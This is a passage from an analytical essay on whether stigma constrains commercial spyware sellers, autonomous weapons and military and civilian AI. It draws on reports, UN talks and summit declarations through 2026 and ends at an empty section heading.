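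Some participants had complained in 2025 that Britain and France wanted to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own spyware industries. Arab governments made a similar complaint about chemical weapons and Israel's nuclear arsenal. Krapiva told Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, that campaigners had wanted more transparency, stricter vetting and mandatory kill switches, which would let a seller shut off a customer's copy. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre, who wants enforceable law, said the guidelines fall short of what would hold the industry to account. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) had called for a binding framework two months earlier. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center thought the final text balanced security and human rights better than the drafts had,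 but noted that nobody has a clear way to track what signatories do.

The French ministry defended the code by arguing that a voluntary code "is not, however, an optional code", because a government gives its word before its peers, its industries and its citizens. The ministry is relying on reputation, which also made China's 2015 promise on trade secrets useful to its accusers. The argument has some merit, because if one of the 14 governments now renews a contract with a seller that ignored obvious abuse, critics can quote the text it endorsed. But they have to find out about the contract first, and most spyware contracts are secret.

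Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* finds that the code's signatories are more likely than other countries to already have strong oversight of government surveillance. Recorded Future expects the industry to split, with some sellers serving the signatories and others serving governments likely to abuse the tools. In that case, the code could work well among its signatories but do almost nothing to protect dissidents in other countries.

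### Has the market shrunk?

The Atlantic Council has published the most thorough attempt to map the commercial spyware trade. Its first edition, in 2024, found 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) raised the count to 561 in 46 countries. On the face of it, the market grew by 29 percent while governments were punishing it.

The figures don't support that conclusion. Graham and colleagues added 130 entries, but only 43 were new in 2024, and the rest had previously been missed. The additions included 55 individuals and 34 investors, but only four spyware vendors. The count also covers everyone known to have been in the trade since 1992. When the researchers found no sign that a company was still active in 2024 and no record that it had closed, they assumed it was still operating, so the count can hardly fall even if many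 companies stop showing signs of activity. They call it a snapshot, not the whole market.

No newer count is available. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) still put the market at more than 500 entities in March 2026. That month the Atlantic Council published a study of the middlemen rather than a new count.

The data show more clearly how these companies behave. Graham and colleagues found that the habits they had described in 2024 continued, including changing names, moving between countries and founding new companies with the same people. Candiru has had at least four other names and is now Saito Tech. But it had changed its name several times before the United States blacklisted it, so not every new name is a response to stigma, and some of these companies just want to be hard to find.

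There is more direct evidence that sellers feel the stigma. In the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* study of middlemen, people in the trade said vendors use brokers and resellers partly to avoid public attention and damage to their reputations. Each broker adds 10 to 15 percent to the price of an exploit, so a chain of three would raise it by a third to a half. One reseller sold Pegasus to Poland's anticorruption bureau with a markup of nearly $1.5 million. Ten resellers sold it to government buyers in Mexico and appear to have written misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name.

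Stigma therefore raises costs, but part of the extra money goes to concealment, which makes later abuses harder to trace. Stigma also fails to stop determined buyers. Bangladesh bans all trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand.

New victims also keep turning up. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. Apple warned Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated corruption in a failed Belgrade project, that it believed spyware had targeted him. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* gave the first public confirmation that attackers had delivered zero-click spyware through targeted advertisements, which they used to put Candiru's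 spyware on devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

The Serbian case matters most for the market because it suggests that NSO or its suppliers were still replacing the exploits that phone makers had blocked, if Pegasus did still work in 2026, five years after the blacklisting. Cases like these cannot show whether abuse is rising or falling, because researchers see only the phones people bring to them.

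### The respectable seller

Paragon, founded in 2019, built its business by contrasting itself with its disgraced rivals. It said it sold only to democracies and gave them access to messages without taking over the whole phone. In December 2024 the American investment firm AE Industrial Partners bought it, reportedly for at least $500 million.

A month later WhatsApp told about 90 users that Graphite had targeted them. One was Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site that had investigated the youth wing of the prime minister's party. Others were activists who helped migrants at sea. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy, saying that the government had declined its offer to help find out what had happened to Cancellato. An Italian parliamentary committee found that the intelligence services had lawfully monitored the activists, but it found no evidence that they had targeted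 Cancellato. The Citizen Lab later confirmed that Graphite had infected the phone of one of his colleagues.

Paragon's decision to drop Italy is probably the clearest example of reputation changing what a spyware company did. Paragon gave up a government customer in western Europe because of how Italy had treated the people it spied on, or at least how it had handled questions afterward. Paragon could accept that loss because its value depended on its good name and, above all, on the American market.

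NSO has made similar claims. It has published reports on its human rights policies since 2021, but the Atlantic Council's study of middlemen found that the 2025 report lacked concrete details about customers and supply chains, among other things. Sellers can also see more than they tend to admit. In December 2025, Amnesty published leaked material showing that Intellexa's staff could connect remotely to customers' Predator systems. That kind of access makes it hard for a seller to claim it doesn't know whom its customers target.

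### America becomes a customer

In September 2024, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary. The Biden White House paused it within weeks to check whether it complied with the 2023 order. The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025, seven months after the Italian cases became public.

In October 2025, a group of American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds bought control of NSO for what the company described as tens of millions of dollars. David Friedman, President Trump's first ambassador to Israel, became executive chairman. NSO wants to get off the blacklist and sell to American police, and an American owner with friends in the administration should help, but the company was still on the list in June 2026.

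On December 30, 2025, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa but kept those on Dilian. One of the three was Sara Hamou, whom it had accused of providing managerial services to the company. Officials called the move a routine response to their petitions and said that each had taken steps to separate from the company. If so, the sanctions worked as intended, because people left a disgraced business to clear their names. But the Treasury published no evidence of the separation, so critics could not check the claim.

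Graham and colleagues found that the number of American investors in spyware also rose, from 11 to 31 in 2024. That is more than any other country has, with Israel at 26 and Italy at 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. In early 2025 an American company, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List for more than three years. The list restricts selling to a company but not buying it. The figures count investors, not dollars, so they may exaggerate the change. Still, an increase of 20 in one year suggests that a link to spyware did not ruin an investor's reputation in finance.

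Graham and colleagues think that the investment undermines American policy. Lawfare's *Good News* argues that spyware is not inherently bad and that the investment gives the United States more control over the industry, because a government can regulate owners on its own soil. Both could be right, since an American owner has more to lose from breaking American law, but the American government also has more reason to overlook what the product does abroad. The Serbian hack happened in 2026, after Simonds's group had bought NSO, which counts somewhat against the hopeful view.

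### Shame, law and money

The fates of seven companies help to separate stigma from the other forces at work.

| Company | What hit it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team (Italy) | A 2015 leak of its files, then the loss of its general export license | A new owner renamed it Memento Labs, which still sells spyware |
| FinFisher (Germany) | Raids, and seizure of its accounts over unlicensed exports | Insolvent in 2022 |
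| QuaDream (Israel) | A 2023 exposure by the Citizen Lab and Microsoft, on top of money trouble | Reportedly closed within weeks |
| NSO Group (Israel) | Exposure, the US blacklist and lawsuits | Sold to American investors in 2025 |
| Candiru (Israel) | Exposure and the US blacklist | Operates as Saito Tech, with an American investor |
| Intellexa (Greece and elsewhere) | The US blacklist, sanctions and a Greek trial | Still attacking phones in late 2025, according to Google |
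| Paragon (Israel) | Exposure in 2025 | American-owned, with American government customers |

Two of the seven companies, FinFisher and QuaDream, closed. Action by prosecutors led to FinFisher's closure, although they were responding to a complaint by press freedom and human rights groups. QuaDream is better evidence that exposure can close a company, but it was already short of money, and publishing its methods also helped defenders block them. Because a company can lose its exploits and its reputation at the same time, it is hard to tell which loss led it to close.

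The difference in price between NSO and Paragon is probably the best measure of how much disgrace lowers a spyware company's value. NSO was worth about $1 billion in 2019 and sold for tens of millions in 2025, while Paragon, which had a clean reputation, sold for at least $500 million. Unlike NSO, Paragon was not on the blacklist and did not face WhatsApp in court, so the gap reflects both legal trouble and stigma. Investors still paid half a billion dollars for Paragon, so their money moved from the notorious seller to the respectable one rather than out of spyware altogether.

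Buyers have faced lighter consequences than sellers. No government seems to have lost an ally or much trade over Pegasus. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European victims facing years of legal battles and getting few answers while governments cite national security to shield their surveillance. Greece comes closest to an exception. The head of its intelligence service and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned in 2022 during the scandal over Predator, and in February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian and three others, who appealed. All four were business people rather than officials.

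The stigma also seems to matter little to a government in danger. Ukraine sought Pegasus before Russia's full-scale invasion, and Israel reportedly refused because it did not want to anger Moscow, not because of the stigma.

When a spyware company closes, its employees also keep their knowledge. QuaDream's founders included former NSO employees, and its engineers still knew how to break into phones after it shut. Campaigners can do little about people like the later users of the Coruna exploits, who had no reputation to attack.

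## Can autonomy in weapons be stigmatized when it is a software function?

Campaigners against spyware could name the companies that sold it. The campaign against autonomous weapons set out to stigmatize a kind of weapon, as the landmine campaign had done. But a weapon's autonomy comes mostly from software, and an army can switch it on, switch it off or use only part of it.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

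A small group of organizations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it in London in April 2013. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, note that several of the founding groups had also worked on landmines. Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, also spoke for the new one. The Oxford Politics Blog quotes her argument that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield crosses a fundamental moral line. By 2020 the campaign had about 160 member groups in 66 countries.

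The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also took many of its methods from the landmine campaign. Members brief diplomats, publish reports, sit on expert panels and lobby ministries at home. Hunt (2020), who worked for Mines Action Canada, advises members in *Campaigners Kit* on dealing with journalists and using social media. Scientists played a larger part than they had against mines. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, describes a 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of an arms race.

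Campaigners had no photographs of victims, so in November 2017 an allied American nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, released the film *Slaughterbots*, made with advice from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, an executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill senators and students. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, objected that the story needed several unlikely things to be true at once. Governments would have to mass-produce such drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and have no defense against them.

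Governments largely agree that the United Nations discusses autonomous weapons because of the campaign. But the campaign has not won a treaty, and some of its sympathizers think it copied the landmine campaign too closely.

### Where is the line?

At first the campaign argued mainly that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, relying on the same rule that had worked against mines. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this argument risks making the weapons acceptable once they can tell the two apart. Sauer supports the campaign and belongs to a network of scientists that helped found it.

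In 2020 Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer went further and compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers. Both earlier campaigns could describe their target in a few words. Autonomous weapons are harder to describe, for four reasons:

- Autonomy is a function, and engineers can add it to almost any weapon, whether a drone, a gun turret or a submarine. A list of autonomous weapons would soon have to include most of an arsenal.
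- It comes in degrees. The same system may steer itself, find targets by itself and still wait for a person before firing, and its crew can change the arrangement during a battle.
- It leaves no characteristic injury. A shell does the same damage whether a person or a program aimed it.
- An autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely operated one, so a photograph of it proves nothing.

The law doesn't draw a clear line against autonomous weapons either. Even their opponents accept that armies could use them lawfully in some narrow circumstances. The weapons do clearly violate the principle of human control over the use of force, but that principle is not yet a binding rule of its own. So on Rosert and Sauer's account, there is no sharp line of the kind a stigma needs.

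The argument is strongest on the last two points, because they remove the evidence that campaigners used against mines. It is weaker on the point that autonomy is a matter of degree. Many rules, such as speed limits, draw a line across something continuous, and people still recognize a driver who goes far beyond the limit.

### Can a campaign frighten people too much?

In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) argue that the campaign's strong stigma has held it back. They call the problem over-securitization, meaning that advocates make a threat look more urgent than a debate among experts would support.

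One problem was that too many people joined in. Robotics researchers wrote about assassinations and the killing of particular ethnic groups, health professionals about weapons of mass destruction, company founders about weapons that terrorists might hack, and governments about arms races and moral responsibility. Because each group described the danger differently, the campaign lost control of its message. The other problem was careless grafting, in which supporters linked the weapons to weapons of mass destruction and, with the help of journalists, to the film *The Terminator*.

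According to Solovyeva and Hynek, this made it easy for governments developing the weapons to dismiss the campaign, since nobody was building a Terminator. In 2018 Russia proposed to define fully autonomous weapons as those that work "without any participation of an operator". Under that definition, a drone that searches for its own targets would arguably not count if a soldier had launched it.

They make a good case that governments exploited the vagueness, but a weaker one that the stigma delayed a treaty. They study only one campaign, and the states that resisted it also had military reasons for doing so. The landmine campaign also compared mines to weapons of mass destruction, and it succeeded. The name "killer robots" may not have mattered much to the public. In a survey that Duck of Minerva describes, 500 Americans answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about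 "killer robots", and the wording made almost no difference to their answers.

*When Stigmatization Does Not Work* suggests a calmer debate among experts, aimed at a minimum that everyone can accept. The UN talks have worked much like that for years because every government has a veto, but they have produced very little.

Campaigners answer the problem of definition by saying that governments can agree to a ban before they agree on exactly what it covers. The ban on cluster munitions supports them. In February 2007, 46 governments promised in Oslo to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and they were still arguing about which weapons that meant when they met in Dublin fifteen months later. Horowitz and Macdonald accept that governments also agreed to ban landmines before settling on a definition, but they doubt that this would work for autonomy, because the category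 could stretch to include guided missiles that armies have used for decades.

The reply is right about procedure, but everyone in Oslo could picture a typical cluster bomb, and they argued over borderline cases. The resulting treaty should also worry opponents of autonomy. It exempts some weapons that scatter only a few explosives, provided, among other conditions, that each explosive can detect and attack a single target. A humanitarian treaty therefore already treats a weapon's ability to find its own target as a safeguard for civilians.

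### A duty instead of a ban

Rosert and Sauer propose asking governments to accept a positive duty to ensure that people keep meaningful control over the use of force, instead of asking them to ban a category of weapon. Stigma would then attach to the lack of human control, regardless of what the weapon looked like or how advanced its software was.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2016 the group named four elements: technology that behaves predictably, accurate information for the user about the target and its surroundings, human judgment in time to affect the outcome, and someone accountable for the result. The Pentagon prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves it to decide what is appropriate. Horowitz and Macdonald object that "meaningful human control" only shifts the dispute from what "autonomous" means to what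 "meaningful" means. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, concedes that writing a requirement for human control into law is difficult, but thinks it feasible.

Rosert and Sauer would base the duty on human dignity. They argue that letting a machine decide whether to kill a person treats that person as an object, however accurate the machine is.

Critics have two good replies to the dignity argument. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes hypothetical machines that distinguish soldiers from civilians more reliably than the best human fighters can. An army might then have a duty to use them, and human virtue would have to "take a back seat to inhuman technological excellence". It is also unclear why firing an artillery shell at a map coordinate respects the victim's dignity more than using a drone that has at least identified the victim. Defenders can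 say that a person weighed the decision to fire the shell, but that may matter little to the victim. Survey experiments also found little sign that the public's concerns were about dignity.

The campaign has since moved much of the way toward Rosert and Sauer's position. Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots* quotes its current demand for a treaty that would ban weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, as well as any system that uses sensors to target people. The treaty would also regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people control them in practice. The table applies these demands to existing weapons. Most of the descriptions come from Solovyeva and Hynek, and the last column is a judgment about how the rules would probably work.

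| Weapon | What it can do alone | What people do | Under the two-part approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot air defense (United States) | Track and fire at incoming missiles and aircraft | Place it, choose the mode, override it | Regulated |
| Harpy drone (Israel) | Circle for hours, then dive on an enemy radar | Choose the area | Regulated |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun (South Korea) | Detect people in the border zone by movement and heat, and fire | Watch by camera, choose the mode | Banned in its autonomous mode |
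| Kargu-2 drone (Turkey) | Disputed | Approve each attack, according to its maker | Depends on the mode |
| Drone with terminal guidance (Ukraine and Russia) | Follow a chosen target after the radio link fails | Pick the target | Regulated |

The ban on targeting people comes closer to giving campaigners a clear line. A designer knows whether a sensor is meant to detect radar signals or human bodies, and a layperson can understand the difference. But the line is still hard to apply in the last two rows. An observer on the ground could not tell which mode a Kargu-2 was in, and a programmer could turn a drone that follows a chosen person into one that chooses the person.

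### Norms that form through use

Armies are getting used to their current practices while diplomats discuss what the rules should be. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that norms come from treaties and public argument, but also form when soldiers and engineers design, train with and operate a weapon, and slowly come to regard one way of using it as normal. If nobody objects, each new deployment becomes the standard for judging the next, and a later treaty may simply write down a lower standard.

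Air defense is the best example of autonomy in weapons. For decades navies and armies have run systems that can fire by themselves, because incoming missiles leave people too little time to react. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A review found that the crews had learned to trust the software. A person was formally in charge of each launch, but had seconds to decide and little information beyond what the software supplied. Few governments concluded that such systems were shameful.

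The war in Ukraine is a harder test of the idea. Both sides jam radio signals, so pilots often lose contact with a drone in the last few hundred meters. Engineers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer automates more of the attack. After a person approves it, a small group of drones works out which of them strikes and when. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The claim came from Russia's enemy, but the drone's wreckage did contain a powerful computer.

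These steps drew little condemnation, and allied governments helped pay for some of them. In 2025 the Pentagon funded tens of thousands of guidance kits for Ukrainian drones. This fits Bode and Huelss's account fairly well. A few years earlier, experts disputed whether a weapon that completes an attack without its operator was acceptable. By 2025 the dispute had moved to whether a person had picked the target.

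Approval can also become a formality. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person an AI system had marked for attack. The Israeli military denied letting software identify militants and said analysts checked each target. Ordinary aircraft carried out the strikes, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered them, but a requirement for meaningful human control might have.

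However, armies have not gone as far as the most alarming forecasts. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists said in November that drones able to strike independently had appeared in only a few instances. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing deployment in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, but it counts all drones, many of which people still fly. Technical limits probably explain some of the restraint. Software still confuses people and objects in crowded or muddy scenes, and commanders do not want drones that attack their own side. Both armies can also avoid jamming without autonomy by using drones that a human pilot controls through a thin optical cable, although the cable adds weight and limits range.

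Manufacturers' public statements show traces of stigma. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, insists that a person remains involved in every attack. That denial is some evidence of stigma, as it is when governments accused of using gas deny it. But Russia's Kalashnikov Group had openly advertised a gun module that selects and fires on targets by itself. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest that companies may play down their products' autonomy to avoid criticism or exaggerate it to win customers. Outsiders can rarely check either kind of claim, and nobody is known to have faced a penalty over Libya.

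Using a weapon does not always weaken the standard against it. Armies used gas for most of the First World War and mines for about a century, and the strongest stigmas against both came afterwards. Bode and Huelss's account seems most accurate when a weapon spreads by small steps, none shocking enough to make people object, and software updates are very well suited to spreading autonomy this way.

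### Fourteen years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose consensus rule led landmine campaigners to pursue the separate Ottawa treaty. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of experts took over in 2017. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after one failed attempt, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed through two review conferences over ten years, partly because of the pandemic.

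Campaigners also took the issue to the General Assembly because no country has a veto there. In 2023 its committee on disarmament passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in the latest vote, on October 29, 2026, 163 countries called for the convention to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine countries abstained. The United States had voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and switched to no in 2025. These resolutions are not binding, but the votes show which countries are willing to be seen in a small minority.

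In September 2026 the convention's members agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which they had lacked for more than a decade. Nearly 130 countries accepted the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign's critics had expected the definition to be the main obstacle, but the talks still broke down two months later, which suggests that the obstacle was at least as much political as definitional.

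The review conference met in Geneva from November 16. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted negotiators to finish a binding treaty within a year. A milder proposal gave them until 2028. By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

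Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in brackets, the diplomatic sign of disagreement, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain. Supporters of a treaty kept giving up points through the night, and by two in the morning the text only proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed.

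The conference ended on November 21 with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Because the decision requires consensus, any member can block the result. Governments will work on the rules for two years without having decided whether they will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters the decision was a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

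### What the largest powers want

Russia fought hard over a few words, which suggests it thought they mattered. Løvold reports that its delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia may expect a treaty to limit weapons it needs in Ukraine, or it may want to keep its veto over everything. Either way, it was willing to be seen as the obstacle, and it seems to have faced no consequences beyond criticism.

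The United States says that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each country should apply it to its own weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Guardian*, adds that the Pentagon has its own working group on the subject. Washington would accept voluntary guidelines. Its policy requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the military builds or fields them, but does not forbid them. On this view, unlawful attacks are disgraceful, but using an autonomous weapon to kill lawfully is not. This is the old position that technology is neutral and only its use matters, which did not prevail in the debate over nuclear weapons.

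China is further from the campaign's position than it seems. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. It also defined these weapons very narrowly, as lethal systems that nobody can stop once they start, that kill indiscriminately and that keep learning by themselves. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on these terms, keep producing drones and give up almost nothing. The Geneva Protocol similarly banned the use of gas but not its development or production, although the stigma on using gas eventually grew strong enough to support a full ban.

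None of the three governments openly defends a machine that kills with no person responsible, so a stigma against such machines remains possible. But all three reject any rule that would let outsiders decide how much human control is enough. They are likely to describe whatever they deploy as under human control, which could make the phrase meaningless.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to seek one outside the convention. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against this because only about 30 countries supported a ban and no influential government was leading them. They suggested that the convention's members decide by vote instead of consensus, as its rules allow. Support is much wider now. In October, France, Germany and Italy, which all have arms industries, joined 50 states in asking for a strict mandate to negotiate, but Britain did not. A separate treaty could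 probably attract enough members to pass Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states. It would also need to influence the armies of states that did not join, as the landmine ban influenced the United States for a time. That was easier with mines because American generals had substitutes for them. For a drone crew facing heavy jamming, the only alternative to autonomy may be the optical cable.

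## Have declarations on artificial intelligence created any stigma?

While diplomats in Geneva spent years arguing over rules for autonomous weapons, governments signed other statements about artificial intelligence much more readily. Most are political declarations, which are public promises with no legal force. Weak promises can still help start a stigma, as the Hague promise on gas did in 1899, but breaking a promise can bring disgrace only if the promise condemns something. Most declarations on AI only recommend good practice. A general who tested an AI system too little would be careless, but would not have broken a simple prohibition, such as a promise never to let a machine launch a nuclear missile.

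### Promises to be careful

The US State Department published a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 and a revised version that November. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* prints the text with commentary. Governments agree in the declaration that armies should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". They also agree to weigh its risks and benefits and to minimize unintended bias and accidents. The measures include testing systems, training the people who use them, and being able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

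Support for the U.S. declaration grew quickly at first. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported 47 endorsing states in November 2023, and *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) reported 54 by the following March. That month, 161 participants from 60 countries met to plan three working groups. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* reported that Israel and Ukraine, both using AI in wars, were also missing from the first list.

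The Netherlands and South Korea began a parallel series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) traces how support for the summits rose and then fell. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first document in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed the declaration on the day, and that the United States and China did not. Spain's foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries.

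Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign (Waldersee 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The Spanish list fits that explanation, since it omits Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia. Finland, which also borders Russia, did sign. If some governments held back to avoid annoying Washington, then they expected more disapproval for signing than for refusing, which is the reverse of how a stigma works.

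In any case, the content of the A Coruña document would make it hard to shame anyone. REAIM (2026) begins with the benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger. Its roughly twenty recommendations invite governments and others to "consider risk assessments", "promote robust testing" and "maintain audit trails", and none names a use of AI that governments should give up. The document recommends that software advising commanders support human judgment and not replace it, but the degree of human involvement need only be "appropriate", so an officer who approved a target in 20 seconds could argue that this was appropriate in the circumstances.

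The A Coruña document rules out little. Ukraine endorsed it, and in March 2026 it opened its battlefield data to partners so that they could train AI models, partly to make drones more autonomous. Dasdan records Ukraine's defense minister saying that "the future of warfare belongs to autonomous systems". That statement broke none of the promises made at A Coruña, because the document contains no objection to such systems.

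In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) criticize most frameworks for military AI for offering broad principles without any way to measure compliance. They also think that proposed definitions of autonomous weapons are too narrow to cover most systems already in use. They would instead require extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and helps to decide on the use of lethal force, even if it only advises. This test is clearer and would cover the targeting software that bans on autonomous weapons miss. But it still leads to oversight rather than condemnation, so an army could use systems that meet the definition without being stigmatized.

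### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also met about civilian AI, beginning in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War.

| Summit | Signed | Stayed out | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia | To study the risks of the most capable models together |
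| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | To work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India | The United States and Britain | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the United States and China | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary cooperation and wider access to AI |

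At Bletchley, governments agreed that advanced AI could do serious harm, but they did not agree that anyone should refrain from any activity. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* lists manipulated content, cybersecurity breaches and biotechnology among the risks they mentioned. Amnesty International's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* called the passages on human rights mere lip service because they left out governments' existing legal obligations.

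The promise made in Seoul had more potential to create stigma. If governments had agreed on how much help with building a biological weapon is too much, releasing a model that gave that much help could have become shameful. But the Paris statement included no thresholds, and the later summits turned toward investment and access. Their names changed too, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in France and the AI Impact Summit in India. The summit with the most signatories in the table also had one of the least demanding declarations.

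### Who decides to launch?

Governments have come closest to setting a clear limit on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The State Department's first draft, in February 2023, called on states to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The department dropped that passage from the November version. Similar language returned in the 2024 Seoul document on military AI, and Just Security reports that this language was the main reason China refused to endorse the document.

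Two months later, on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China agreed to this with one rival after rejecting something similar from a group of more than 60 countries, possibly because the Lima wording is narrower. It covers the decision but not the software that informs it.

A Soviet false alarm shows why that gap matters. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that in September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false. A human was in control, but the result depended on Petrov doubting the warning. A president who trusted a mistaken AI warning and ordered a launch would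 still have kept the Lima promise.

The nuclear powers are also reluctant to let others write the rule. RSIS reports that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. An expert commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear launches, but the governments that met at A Coruña left that recommendation out.

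Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but the two countries could use it without regarding any AI capability as shameful.

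Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A small drone strike would fall under the first version but probably not the second. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work.

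It is hard to shame someone for breaking an unwritten promise. China's accusers could quote its 2015 promise on trade secrets, but anyone who accused China or the United States of breaking the Shenzhen agreement would first have to establish what the agreement was.

### Calls for red lines

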